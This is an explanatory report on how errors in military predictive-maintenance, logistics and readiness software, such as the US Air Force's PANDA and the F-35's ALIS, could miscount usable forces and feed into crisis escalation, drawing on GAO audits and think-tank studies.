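# How Errors in Military Maintenance, Logistics and Readiness AI Could Escalate a Crisis

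## What military support AI is and how its errors could reach a crisis

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast which engine parts will soon fail, estimate how much fuel and ammunition a unit will need, and help staff officers judge whether that unit could fight next week. Support-function AI is AI used for such work in maintenance, supply, transport or readiness reporting, and it has no part in finding or striking targets. A wrong forecast about spare parts could still reach a commander, change what forces do, and make a confrontation between two states worse. Most writing about AI and war instead concerns autonomous weapons or the decision to launch nuclear missiles.

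No publicly documented crisis has started with an error in military support AI. The path from a bad forecast to a crisis is inferred from known weaknesses in the software, some experiments, and a history of false alarms from older systems. Because that path has several steps, each deserves its own check.

### Maintenance, logistics and readiness

Grand-Clément (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, lists 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or engages a target. Eight belong to command and control, seven to information management, two to logistics and one to training. She uses "logistics" broadly, for the movement, supply and monitoring of people and equipment that sustain an operation, so maintenance falls under it. Distinguishing three functions makes it easier to trace an error.

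AI's main contribution to military maintenance is predictive maintenance, which means replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of waiting for it to break or following a fixed schedule. According to The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, a US Army official told the Pentagon's inspector general that software identifies when a part on the Army's UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter starts to show a negative trend, so that maintainers can replace it.

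Logistics, in the narrower sense, means moving people and supplies to where a force needs them. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s to optimise the transport of personnel and supplies.

A readiness assessment is a judgement of whether a unit has the people, equipment, supplies and training for its mission. Grand-Clément counts early warning about the physical and medical readiness of personnel as an already feasible use of AI. Such a system might flag that too many soldiers in a battalion are unfit to deploy.

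These functions use one another's outputs. A maintenance forecast goes into a readiness figure, and a poor readiness figure is a reason to move supplies. A common-mode error (one fault that makes many outputs wrong in the same direction at once) is therefore more worrying than unrelated mistakes, which tend to cancel out in a total.

### From a forecast to a commander's desk

A forecast matters in a crisis only if it reaches someone with authority. It often reaches them through a decision-support system, which is software that describes a situation, predicts what may follow or recommends an action to a human decision-maker. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls these functions descriptive, predictive and prescriptive.

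For a hypothetical fleet of 400 army trucks, a descriptive system organises current data to show that 310 trucks run today. A predictive system uses past patterns to forecast that 240 will run in a month. A prescriptive system recommends an action, such as flying 70 gearboxes to a forward depot.

Descriptive systems can also influence a commander's decisions. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that the way a system presents information, including its formatting and phrasing, may lead people to escalatory conclusions even when it recommends nothing. A screen that shows "60 per cent available" in red only describes, but few commanders would read it as neutral. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the effect.

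They also note that AI's predictions can be very good when they rest on physical laws, such as where a ballistic missile will land. Its predictions about intentions are much less reliable because it has to infer thoughts from actions. Gearbox wear depends mostly on physical laws, unlike whether a brigade will hold together under fire.

### Escalation and entanglement

A bad forecast from a support system can change a state's force posture, meaning where its forces are, how they are equipped and how quickly they can act. That change can then alter a rival's threat perception, which is the rival government's belief about the state's ability and intention to attack.

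SIPRI divides escalation into the usual three kinds. In deliberate escalation, a state intends to escalate. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but does not expect to cross a rival's threshold. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorized act.

Support-function AI could contribute to inadvertent, accidental or deliberate escalation. Escalation is inadvertent if a commander intentionally orders a huge shipment of parts because of a bad forecast, and a rival mistakes the shipment for preparations to attack and mobilizes. It is accidental if scheduling software releases a convoy that nobody authorized. It is deliberate if a government attacks because inaccurate readiness figures led it to expect a quick win. People tend to overlook this last case because the phrase "AI error" suggests an accident.

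Whether such errors could affect nuclear weapons depends largely on entanglement, meaning that conventional and nuclear forces share bases, aircraft, communications or support. SIPRI's paper gives three examples. US early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional strikes on ships, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range missiles that may carry either kind of warhead. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives a hypothetical case in which an AI has authority to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the same satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them could well see a strategic threat, even though no AI was involved in nuclear command.

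A bomber needs the same engine overhaul whether it will carry nuclear or conventional weapons, so an outsider who sees a burst of engine work at a bomber base cannot tell from the work alone which mission it serves. Ordinary support software may also not stay separate from nuclear systems. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officials see a role for AI in helping personnel manage maintenance and logistics within the nuclear command enterprise, though they insist that a machine alone will never decide to use the weapons.

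### Seven links and two routes

An error could lead to a crisis in seven steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical fleet of bombers that can carry conventional or nuclear weapons.

1. Data: sensors record engine vibration. A new lubricant has slightly changed the readings.
2. Model output: the software classes the new readings as early wear and forecasts that many engines will fail within weeks.
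3. Summary for commanders: staff condense hundreds of forecasts into one line, that a third of the fleet will be out of action by the end of the month.
4. Decision: the commander sends engines and mechanics to the bomber bases and orders urgent repairs.
5. Visible activity: transport aircraft arrive at odd hours, and bombers come out of their hangars for engine tests.
6. The rival's interpretation: foreign analysts see unexplained activity at bases that also handle nuclear weapons.
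7. The rival's response: the rival disperses its own missiles or raises its alert level, and the first state now has something alarming to interpret in its turn.

An error can be stopped at each of the six steps between links in the chain. For example, a mechanic may open an engine and find nothing wrong, or a foreign analyst may remember a similar flurry of activity last spring. The real odds are unknown, but suppose for illustration that an error has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each step. About one error in 64 would then reach the end. If the chance of surviving each step rose to 80 per cent, about one in four would. This illustrates why a long chain is less reassuring in a crisis than in peacetime, since tired staff and suspicious analysts may weaken all the checks at once.

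An error can cause harm along this chain by two routes. The first is misjudged strength, where a state makes a harmful decision because it is wrong about its own forces. If its systems overstate readiness, it may refuse a compromise or begin a fight that it cannot sustain. If they understate readiness, it may mobilise early or rely more on other weapons. SIPRI notes that a nuclear-armed state which perceives its conventional forces as inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a conventional war. A false readiness figure would have the same effect as a true one if leaders believed it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a report by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, identifies a related danger, which is that leaders base their choices on their assessment of the military balance but find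 it hard to assess how AI changes that balance.

In the misread-activity route, the rival makes the mistake. Intelligence services watch for warning indicators, which are observable activities, such as moving blood supplies, that analysts treat as possible signs of attack. A needless surge of supplies or repairs may resemble one of these indicators. This can happen even when the software is right, since a correct forecast can also set off a large shipment. An error makes matters worse because the activity fits no known exercise or season and the state responsible may not itself understand why it happened.

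That second difficulty would matter a great deal once a rival demanded an explanation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a remark by Meserole, from a 2023 conversation about AI in nuclear command, that an accident which a rival interprets as aggression would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. The paper adds that trust between states suffers when a government can neither explain such a failure convincingly nor guarantee that it won't happen again. This discussion concerns weapons platforms, where the failure is catastrophic. A supply error would usually leave governments with more to discuss and more time to do so, but the one responsible would face the same problem of giving a credible explanation.

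The two routes can also combine. In the bomber example, the state underestimates its own fleet, and the rival then misreads the state's attempt to fix the supposed shortfall.

How far a support error could escalate a crisis depends on the rival. Russia and the United States keep deployed nuclear forces that they can launch within minutes on warning of an attack. SIPRI observes that China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which makes a launch slower. Missile flight times between neighbours such as India and Pakistan are short, which leaves less time to decide. Lin expects any nuclear use to grow out of a conventional war, as do McDonnell and colleagues. A support error would therefore matter mainly by helping to start or widen such a war, rather than by leading directly to nuclear use.

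### In what sense the pathway is overlooked

Chernavskikh and Palayer identify three places where military AI could add to nuclear risk: nuclear command and control, the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and military applications outside nuclear systems. Their paper is about the third, whose influence on escalation they call "relatively underexplored". It examines decision support and conventional systems with counterforce potential, meaning the ability to hit an adversary's military forces, including the nuclear forces it would need to retaliate. Decision support may leave leaders less time for judgement and bias them towards acting on advice they cannot inspect. Better autonomous counterforce systems may persuade a state facing them that it must use its nuclear weapons early or lose them.

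Chernavskikh and Palayer do not analyse maintenance and supply separately, but some of their reasoning still applies. They argue that the danger of decision support comes less from removing humans than from damaging the conditions under which humans gather, analyse and pass on information. Readiness figures depend on those conditions too. Their reasoning about counterforce applies much less, because a parts forecast does not threaten an adversary's missiles.

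Military support AI has not been entirely overlooked. Analysts have known for years that militaries use AI in support roles, and some have already connected it with nuclear risk. McDonnell and colleagues list the operation and maintenance of nuclear forces among five areas where AI could significantly raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses it and how. *Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), names logistics and maintenance as one of four areas far removed from any launch decision, where senior decision-makers may not immediately recognise AI's presence. Such work leaves open how a particular support error would lead to a particular misjudgement.

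Later work has only partly filled this gap. On 22–23 September 2025, SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm with diplomats and experts, including some from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Participants worked through three scenarios to examine whether military AI creates new escalation risks or worsens old ones. SIPRI said the results would inform a forthcoming publication. SIPRI's October 2025 report on AI and nuclear weapons focuses on nuclear and nuclear-related systems and on human control. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) finds that national policies and multilateral forums have still not thoroughly explored the risks from growing interaction between nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities.

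Detailed work on military support software tends not to examine how its errors could cause escalation. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that predictive maintenance may learn too little from catastrophic failures, which often destroy the data along with the aircraft, and may cope badly with the novel conditions of war. They treat these as technical problems. The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) comes closer, describing how an intruder could corrupt scheduling data in Chinese military logistics and how commanders could lose track of their own supplies. Yet the escalation it warns of would come from attacks on civilian ports and railways, not from a commander or a rival drawing the wrong conclusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) correctly describes escalation in general as the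 combined result of automated systems, human decisions and incomplete information, but mentions logistics only as something AI may improve.

### The case that support AI is low-risk

The gap may exist because there is not much to find. Support software doesn't select targets, and its forecasts often leave a mechanic or planner time to notice a mistake. Lin gives the fullest version of this view. He proposes six conditions that each make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky and so strengthen the case for it: mistakes do little harm; the commercial world does something similar; people have time to review the output; they can test it against a clear ground truth; the rest of the system can carry on without the AI; and some mechanism can limit the worst consequences of failure.

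Predictive maintenance is his example of a low-stakes use. Errors there "might result in minor inconveniences", so it is a sensible place to gain experience before using AI for tasks such as recommending courses of action. It also suits his other conditions well, since civilian aviation already uses similar techniques and a mechanic can inspect the suspect part. Wood and colleagues take a similar view of mission-support systems such as automated aerial refuelling, which they think raise mostly technical problems and few ethical or legal ones. The Atlantic Council, in a report on NATO, argues that military AI brings no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once operations depend on the systems.

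Lin seems clearly right about a single part on a single aircraft, but his conditions hold less well as forecasts are combined into a judgement about a whole force. A crisis leaves less time for review. The judgement is also harder to check, because a mechanic can open a gearbox but only combat fully tests whether a brigade can fight. Personnel may also become less able to work without the AI. Experts whom Grand-Clément consulted feared that people would lose planning skills if AI took over the task. Lin considers subjective assessments and recommended courses of action riskier than problems with measurable answers, and a system used to advise a general on whether to deploy moves some way towards those riskier uses.

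Grand-Clément accepts that AI in these earlier tasks may not have the same repercussions for escalation and loss of life as AI in targeting. But she questions how anyone decides that a task is "low risk", and warns that handing even such tasks to AI could have unforeseen effects on the pace and scale of a conflict. She also suggests that decision-makers may find this use of AI less controversial because it is less visible, which makes its adoption more likely.

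## How predictive maintenance miscounts usable equipment

In Lin's example of a low-stakes error, a wrong forecast about a single part leads a mechanic to change a gearbox too early, and the air force loses some money. But commanders mostly work from the number of aircraft or vehicles that can go out tomorrow. Small errors about each machine can add up to a large error in that number.

### From sensor readings to a fleet count

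Maintenance forecasts draw on sensor readings from the machine, such as vibration, temperature and oil pressure, and on repair logs, which record each part's age and when and why it was replaced. The US Air Force's main tool, the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), uses both. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* page, one method applies machine learning to the history of component failures, and the other analyses sensor data to detect parts whose performance is degrading.

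Both methods help to estimate remaining useful life, which is the operating time a part has left before it fails or becomes too worn to use. A standard way to estimate it from failure history is the Weibull distribution, whose survival function is

S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

Here t is the part's operating hours since new, and S(t) is the share of parts that still work at that age. The term exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. The scale η (eta) is the age by which about 63 per cent of parts have failed. The shape β (beta) describes how the risk of failure changes with age. If β is below 1, parts fail mostly when young; if it is 1, the risk is the same at every age; and if it is above 1, the risk rises as parts wear out.

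A maintainer usually has a part that has already survived to some age a, and wants to know whether it will last through the next mission. If t now stands for the length of that mission in hours, the chance of failure during it is

1 − S(a + t)/S(a)

Dividing by S(a) leaves out the parts that failed before they reached age a.

Suppose a hypothetical fuel pump has η = 1,000 hours and β = 3. After 600 hours of use, it has about a 1.1 per cent chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, compared with about one in a million for a new pump. Half of the pumps that reach 600 hours will last at least another 370 hours, and this median is one way to state their remaining useful life.

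Suppose the air force replaces any pump with more than a 2 per cent chance of failing on the next mission. Under this threshold, the 600-hour pump stays in. Now suppose an analyst estimates η at 800 hours instead of 1,000, perhaps because some logs recorded routine replacements as failures. The computed chance of failure rises to 2.1 per cent, the estimated remaining life falls to about 230 hours, and the software flags every pump of that age in the fleet, even though the pumps' condition has not changed.

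Engineers have good reason to set low thresholds for flagging faults, because missing a fault may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew, which is worse than spending some hours on a false alarm. But if staff then use the flags to count usable aircraft, a threshold chosen for flight safety will tend to make the fleet look weaker than it is.

The count also depends on what "usable" means. The US services report a mission capable rate, the percentage of time that aircraft held by units can fly and perform at least one of their tasked missions, and a full mission capable rate, which counts only the time they can perform all of them. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the F-35 fighter's mission capable rate for fiscal 2025 at 44 per cent and its full mission capable rate at 25 per cent, down from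 67 and 38 per cent in 2021. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to new aircraft that arrived unable to perform missions because their software was late. That part of the decline would not mean that older jets had got worse.

### False alarms and missed faults

Imagine a fleet of 100 aircraft, of which 5 have a fault. The model catches 90 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound aircraft. Suppose also that the fleet count leaves out every flagged aircraft until someone clears it. (Not every force would do this, since a forecast may just create a work order while the aircraft keeps flying.)

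On average, the model flags 4.5 of the 5 faulty aircraft and 9.5 of the 95 sound ones. Only about a third of these 14 flags are correct, and the display shows 86 usable aircraft when there are 95. Although the model detects 90 per cent of faulty aircraft, most of its flags are wrong because sound aircraft far outnumber faulty ones.

The table adds three variations. In the first, a faulty software update raises the rate of false flags to 40 per cent. In the second, the model catches only half of all faults in the same fleet. In the third, it again catches only half, but hard use has left the fleet with 40 faulty aircraft.

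| Situation | Faulty aircraft flagged | Sound aircraft flagged | Shown as usable | Actually usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 4.5 | 9.5 | 86 | 95 |
| Faulty update, 40% false flags | 4.5 | 38 | about 57 | 95 |
| Model catches half of faults | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 | 95 |
| Same weak model, 40 aircraft faulty | 20 | 6 | 74 | 60 |

After the faulty update, only about one flag in ten is correct, and the fleet appears to have lost nearly a third of its strength overnight.

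Real systems may do far better than a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) reports an airline's claim that more than 95 per cent of its predictive maintenance prompts are valid. To match that figure, the model in the example could wrongly flag only about one in 400 sound aircraft. An airline with regular routes and long records might manage this. The US military services had no comparable figure because they generally lacked metrics for the results of predictive maintenance.

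Missed faults are harder to see in the totals. When the model in the example starts to miss half the faults, the displayed total rises from 86 to 88, so someone who judged the software by that total would think it had improved. The harm is limited in a healthy fleet, since a model cannot miss more than 5 faulty aircraft if only 5 exist. The last row is more worrying because the display overstates the force by 14 aircraft when a commander might be deciding whether to fight.

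Forecasting methods also cannot recover faults that were never recorded. The *F-35 Lightning II* assessment for fiscal 2025, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes how pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The jet's logistics software, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing. The fleet's reliability figures therefore understate a problem that, according to the test office, could have severe consequences in combat.

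### Independent errors and common-mode errors

If each aircraft's error is independent of the others, the fleet total is fairly steady, because some aircraft get a false flag while others escape one, and these differences partly cancel. In the normal case above, the number of flags has a standard deviation of about 3, so the display would read between 80 and 92 on most days. The typical scatter is about 3 per cent of the fleet when there are 100 aircraft, and about 1 per cent when there are 1,000.

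Even when errors are independent, the count is still nine aircraft too low on average, because false alarms greatly outnumber missed faults. But this shortfall stays roughly constant, so staff who know their software can allow for it.

A common-mode error behaves differently, and a short formula makes clear why. Let the error for each aircraft have variance σ² (sigma squared, a measure of its spread), let n be the number of aircraft, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the average error is then

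σ² × [1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n]

As the fleet grows, the first term shrinks, but the second approaches ρσ². Even a weak correlation of ρ = 0.1 among the 95 sound aircraft raises the typical scatter in false flags from about 3 aircraft to about 9.

The faulty update is a more extreme case because it raises the false-alarm rate for every aircraft at once. It removes about 28 aircraft from the display in a fleet of 100 and about 285 in a fleet of 1,000. A smaller drop might have passed as noise, but a drop from 86 to 57 is more than nine times the normal scatter. An officer who knows some statistics will correctly rule out chance, and the obvious remaining explanation, that the aircraft have deteriorated, is wrong.

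Such an error could come from a software update, a recalibrated sensor, a wrong value of η in a shared table, or an adversary who corrupts sensor data. Centralised systems make it easier for one fault to spread. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes a single central computer unit, owned by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, through which all F-35 data passed. Fortune (2016) reported a GAO warning that problems with ALIS could "take the entire F-35 fleet offline", though the military insisted that they would not keep the aircraft from flying. As far as public records show, the fleet-wide failure did not happen, but a design with one central unit still gives a bad update or a corrupted file a route to every squadron.

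### How war changes the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions reflected in a model's training data and those in which people use the model. Nearly all maintenance data come from peacetime, when crews fly planned routes and mechanics follow a schedule. In war, the same aircraft may fly several times a day from dusty airstrips with heavier loads, and mechanics may repair them hurriedly with parts taken from wrecks.

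Suppose such use cuts the fuel pump's η from 1,000 hours to 700. The true chance that a 600-hour pump fails on the next ten-hour mission is then about 3.2 per cent, well over the 2 per cent threshold. Software that still uses the peacetime value computes 1.1 per cent and does not flag the pump. The count therefore overstates the number of usable aircraft, and the error is repeated for every aircraft with an ageing pump.

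The model can also err in the other direction and flag equipment that has no fault, because vibration from a rough airstrip may resemble that of a worn bearing. Nobody can say in advance which error will be larger, and the answer may differ between two parts of the same aircraft. A planner therefore can't correct the count by adding or subtracting a margin.

Douglas Birkey of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, said that the F-35s in Operation Epic Fury had a proper supply of parts and seasoned maintainers. The magazine noted that such support inevitably strains the rest of the fleet. Data from those jets would reflect the best available support, so a model trained on them could be much too optimistic about a squadron that had given its spares and best mechanics to frontline units.

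Even in peacetime, the equipment in service can differ from the equipment in a model's training data. F-35 programme officials told GAO that several configurations of the jet are in service, each with its own maintenance practices and parts needs. A model trained mostly on older configurations may misjudge newer ones.

Wood and colleagues warned that data is lost in catastrophic failures. This loss also introduces survivor bias, because the records come mainly from machines that returned. Suppose 40 helicopter gearboxes begin to fail in flight during a campaign. Thirty fail slowly enough for the crew to land, and ten fail so fast that the aircraft is lost with its data. The surviving records understate the number of failures by a quarter. Worse, they contain only slow failures, so a model trained on them may treat a long rise in vibration as the normal warning sign and miss the fast failures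 that kill crews.

Statisticians' standard way to handle incomplete histories is called censoring. When an aircraft is lost, they record that its gearbox lasted at least until the final reading and make no claim about what happened afterward. This works if the aircraft was lost for an unrelated reason, such as a missile hit, but it misleads if the gearbox caused the loss. When an aircraft is lost over enemy territory, investigators may never learn the cause.

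When a mechanic removes a part because a model forecast its failure, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. Analysts can learn something by stripping the part down in a workshop, provided they know why it was removed. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that the services had no standardised way to distinguish parts removed because of a forecast from those removed for other reasons. Without one, it is hard to see how the services could have measured their false-alarm rates or kept needless removals out of the failure histories used to train the next model.

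### How far American forces use these forecasts

The same audit began as a study of whether predictive maintenance had met its cost and availability goals. The auditors had to change the question because they found that the Department of Defense had not fully implemented the practice on any weapon system. Full implementation meant that units regularly replaced parts based on forecasts, not just in tests and pilot projects. The department's first policy on the subject dated from 2002. The obstacles included a culture of running parts until they failed, a shortage of money, and a lack of accurate, usable data and algorithms.

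GAO reached much the same view in December 2022. The services had pilot projects but did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials cited successes, including cases on the AH-64 Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter where a forecast may have prevented an accident, but acknowledged that these examples came from limited experience. GAO made 16 recommendations. According to the status page for GAO's *Military Readiness*, the Army expected in May 2024 that its first formal predictive maintenance programmes would begin in fiscal 2027, and that metrics to evaluate them would possibly follow in the same year.

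These findings give less reason for alarm about the recent past, because if units rarely acted on forecasts, bad forecasts rarely changed what they did.

The Air Force has since gone furthest with predictive maintenance, and in 2023 it made PANDA its system of record, the official source for such data. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office's CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* announcement, the software then covered 16 types of aircraft and routinely generated over 30,000 maintenance recommendations and sensor alerts. Its developer, C3 AI, says it covers 3,110 aircraft and has more than 800 active users. GovConWire reports that the Air Force later awarded the company a $450 million contract modification for the platform.

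The Air Force's list of PANDA's benefits includes predicting the future health of weapon systems so that planners can "select/deploy the most reliable force package". If planners use the forecast this way, it helps decide which aircraft go to a crisis, and a common-mode error could make a sound squadron look unfit to send. Yet in January 2024 the Air Force told GAO that it was still updating its plan to include quantifiable metrics for judging predictive maintenance. The number of alerts measures how active the system is, but not how many of those alerts are right.

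The quality of the underlying logs is also uncertain. In AVweb's *Air Force Looks To Update Maintenance Procedures*, Colonel Nathan Stuckey of the Rapid Sustainment Office, which developed PANDA with C3 AI, said the "primary way that we manage our aircraft is through paper forms and binders". Somebody has to copy such records into a database before a model can use them, and copying introduces mistakes.

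The Army is working on that earlier stage through its Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Maintenance program (AIAM), a pilot as of October 2026. Soldiers can use it to ask questions of digitised repair manuals, document faults and look up parts. Lawrence (2026), in *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*, reports that AIAM holds 200 to 250 manuals and that roughly 4,000 users have given feedback. Early versions produced many hallucinations (fluent but invented answers), which the developers reduced by having the AI pull text directly from the manuals.

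AIAM does not yet forecast failures, though Colonel Cory Armstead, who helps run the work, described that as the vision. It could still affect the fleet count because it helps write the repair logs. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美陸軍導入 AI 輔助維護系統 加速裝備修繕提升妥善率* (2026), it can fill in the Army's maintenance forms automatically and send the data to unit commanders in real time. A wrong entry could reach a commander quickly and later become training data for a forecasting model. But supervisors vet the faults that soldiers document, and the Army will keep teaching maintainers to use paper manuals as a backup, so the pilot keeps some protection that a fully automatic system would lack.

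### How bad records grounded sound F-35s

The best-documented case of software undercounting usable aircraft comes from ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. The part that failed was ordinary record-keeping and used no machine learning. Many F-35 parts come with an electronic record of details such as the part's remaining hours of life. The programme's rules allow an aircraft to fly only if ALIS holds a record for each of these parts. When a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground.

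Users at all five bases GAO visited for its 2020 report said records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. ALIS often marked aircraft as grounded when maintainers knew the parts were safe and correctly installed. One base had between 0 and 400 such problems a week over six months of 2019. Many parts arrived without records, including 213 of the 263 spares delivered to one location in June 2018.

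One base reported that its aircraft spent 9,262 hours on the ground over a year, or 9 per cent of possible flight hours, waiting for answers to ALIS-related requests, mainly about parts records. Another base lost 2,200 hours in six months. The Pentagon had not worked out how much problems with ALIS affected the readiness of the whole fleet.

People at the bases worked around the software's errors. Squadron leaders could decide to fly an aircraft despite bad records, although practice varied by base and by type of part. Users at one base said their leaders commonly did so even when a single aircraft had more than 20 such records. Maintainers also kept their own spreadsheets, which one base estimated took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year. GAO describes lost flying time and extra work but doesn't report any confusion in a crisis. The case is good evidence that a support system can misreport sound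 aircraft on a large scale for years, and that the people closest to the aircraft will notice.

Its successor, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), has so far changed the hardware more clearly than the data. The F-35 Joint Program Office had fielded the first 14 sets of new equipment by January 2022. Air Force Materiel Command describes them as 75 per cent smaller and lighter than the old servers, which should help squadrons that struggled to ship ALIS overseas. They can run both ALIS software and future ODIN applications. Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reported that the new software had slipped by about two years. In its fiscal 2025 assessment, the Pentagon's test office still described ODIN as "the system replacing ALIS" and recommended that ODIN record in-flight resets automatically.

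Oversight has improved. According to GAO's status page for *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the Pentagon produced evidence in April 2026 of performance measures for ODIN and of a process for tracking its effect on mission capable rates. GAO had asked for performance measures since 2014. These measures do not themselves fix the problems they track, and the F-35 programme's parts records are still incomplete. *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports GAO's finding that more than 17,000 F-35 parts, worth at least $1.3 billion, are missing from official records. These inventory gaps do not necessarily mean that aircraft were wrongly grounded, but software that plans repairs needs accurate records of which parts exist.

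### Whether mechanics would catch the error

In peacetime, inspections mostly correct the count when a predictive maintenance system wrongly flags a part. The flag only sends a mechanic to look, and if the part is sound, the mechanic clears the aircraft and it counts as usable again. Mechanics also don't need to inspect everything to expose a common-mode error, which affects many aircraft in the same way.

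Suppose the hypothetical fleet has enough staff to inspect five flagged aircraft a day, and the number on the display has just fallen to 57. Inspecting five flagged aircraft chosen at random would nearly settle, within a day, whether the update or real deterioration caused the drop. If the update caused it, about one flag in ten is correct, and the mechanics will probably find one fault or none. If the fleet has really deteriorated enough to produce that many flags, about 86 per cent of them are correct, and the mechanics will probably find four or five faults.

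Correcting the count takes longer, because at five a day the mechanics need more than eight days to clear all the flags, compared with three in normal operation. A leader who must decide within two days would see about 66 aircraft listed as fit to fly when 95 actually are. The sample helps that leader only if someone suspects the software, chooses the aircraft at random and reports the result in time. During a mobilisation, mechanics are more likely to start with the aircraft the squadron needs first.

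Some inspections also need rare skills. In *Military Readiness*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Maurer (2026) cites programme officials who said that only two available technicians were trained for one type of maintenance on the B-2 bomber. A false alarm in their speciality could take a long time to clear. The B-2's apparent condition also matters more than that of most aircraft, because it can carry both conventional and nuclear weapons.

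When the software misses a fault, it shows the aircraft as healthy, so nobody sends a mechanic to inspect it. Routine checks before flight will find some of these faults, but wear inside a sealed gearbox may show no outward sign.

The F-35 case shows that a mechanic's knowledge corrects the fleet figure only if the system accepts it. Maintainers had already checked the parts and knew they were sound, but ALIS still marked the aircraft as grounded until the contractor resolved the paperwork, which sometimes took months.

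Squadrons can get around this by ignoring the software. One F-35 commander told GAO that he normally required his maintainers to fix data problems before a flight, but in a war his squadron would fly with missing or inaccurate data and accept the risk. That would put sound aircraft back in the air, but it would also increase the danger from real faults. Users warned GAO that people who constantly dismiss false alerts may one day dismiss a true one. Unless the squadron reported that it was overriding the software, a headquarters that relied on the software would still count those aircraft as grounded while they were flying missions.

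## How readiness assessments misjudge military strength

A readiness assessment covers people, supplies and training as well as the number of usable aircraft or vehicles. Armed forces condense these into a grade for each unit, and national leaders see the combined grades of many units. Errors can enter at each stage, and the best-documented ones came from people rather than software.

### How a unit gets its grade

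US units report through the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS). Herrera (2020), in *The Fundamentals of Military Readiness*, a guide for the US Congress, explains how commanders score four areas from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

- Personnel (P): how many of the unit's authorised people it could deploy, how many of those are qualified for their posts, and how many senior people it has.
- Supply (S): how much of its critical equipment, such as tanks, and other essential equipment, such as radios, the unit holds or could get within 72 hours.
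- Equipment readiness (R): how much of that equipment is fully mission capable. Errors in counting usable vehicles enter the grade here.
- Training (T): how well the unit performs its essential tasks.

The first three scores come mostly from ratios, while the training score depends more on the commander's judgement. The commander marks each essential task as trained (3 points), needing practice (2 points) or untrained (1 point). A unit with two trained tasks, two that need practice and one untrained task gets 11 points out of a possible 15, or 73 per cent. That would normally earn a T-2, but the untrained task lowers the rating to T-3.

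The overall grade, or C-level, is the lowest of the four scores, though the commander can raise or lower it. A C-1 unit can undertake its full wartime mission, a C-2 unit most of it and a C-3 unit many parts of it, while a C-4 unit needs more resources or training. Commanders also report "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" on whether the unit can perform each essential task and each mission. No formula converts the task answers into a mission answer.

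DRRS combines these reports across the services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in September 2026, the Pentagon uses the data to prepare its readiness reports to Congress. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, also assesses whether the forces could carry out their wartime missions together. Unit grades alone are not enough for that assessment, since two ready brigades may depend on the same transport aircraft.

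### What one grade leaves out

Suppose one battalion scores 1 for personnel, supply and equipment but 3 for training, and another scores 3 in all four areas. Both get an overall grade of C-3, so a leader who sees only that grade can't tell them apart. But the first might need a few weeks on a training range, while the second needs people, vehicles and repairs, and may be of little use for a year.

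The lowest-score rule is cautious when errors are random. If a unit deserves a 1 in all four areas, and each area has an independent 10 per cent chance of a score that is too low, the unit will fall below C-1 about 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). But the rule gives little protection against deliberate inflation. The first battalion's commander can turn a C-3 into a C-1 by raising only the training score, which is the hardest for anyone else to check.

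According to GAO's 2000 report *Army National Guard*, National Guard brigades estimated that they would need 42 days of training or less to be ready for war once called up. Gulf War experience and a 1996 RAND study pointed to 70–80 days. Some brigade officials told the auditors they felt pressure to give the lower figure because a higher one would have meant a low readiness rating.

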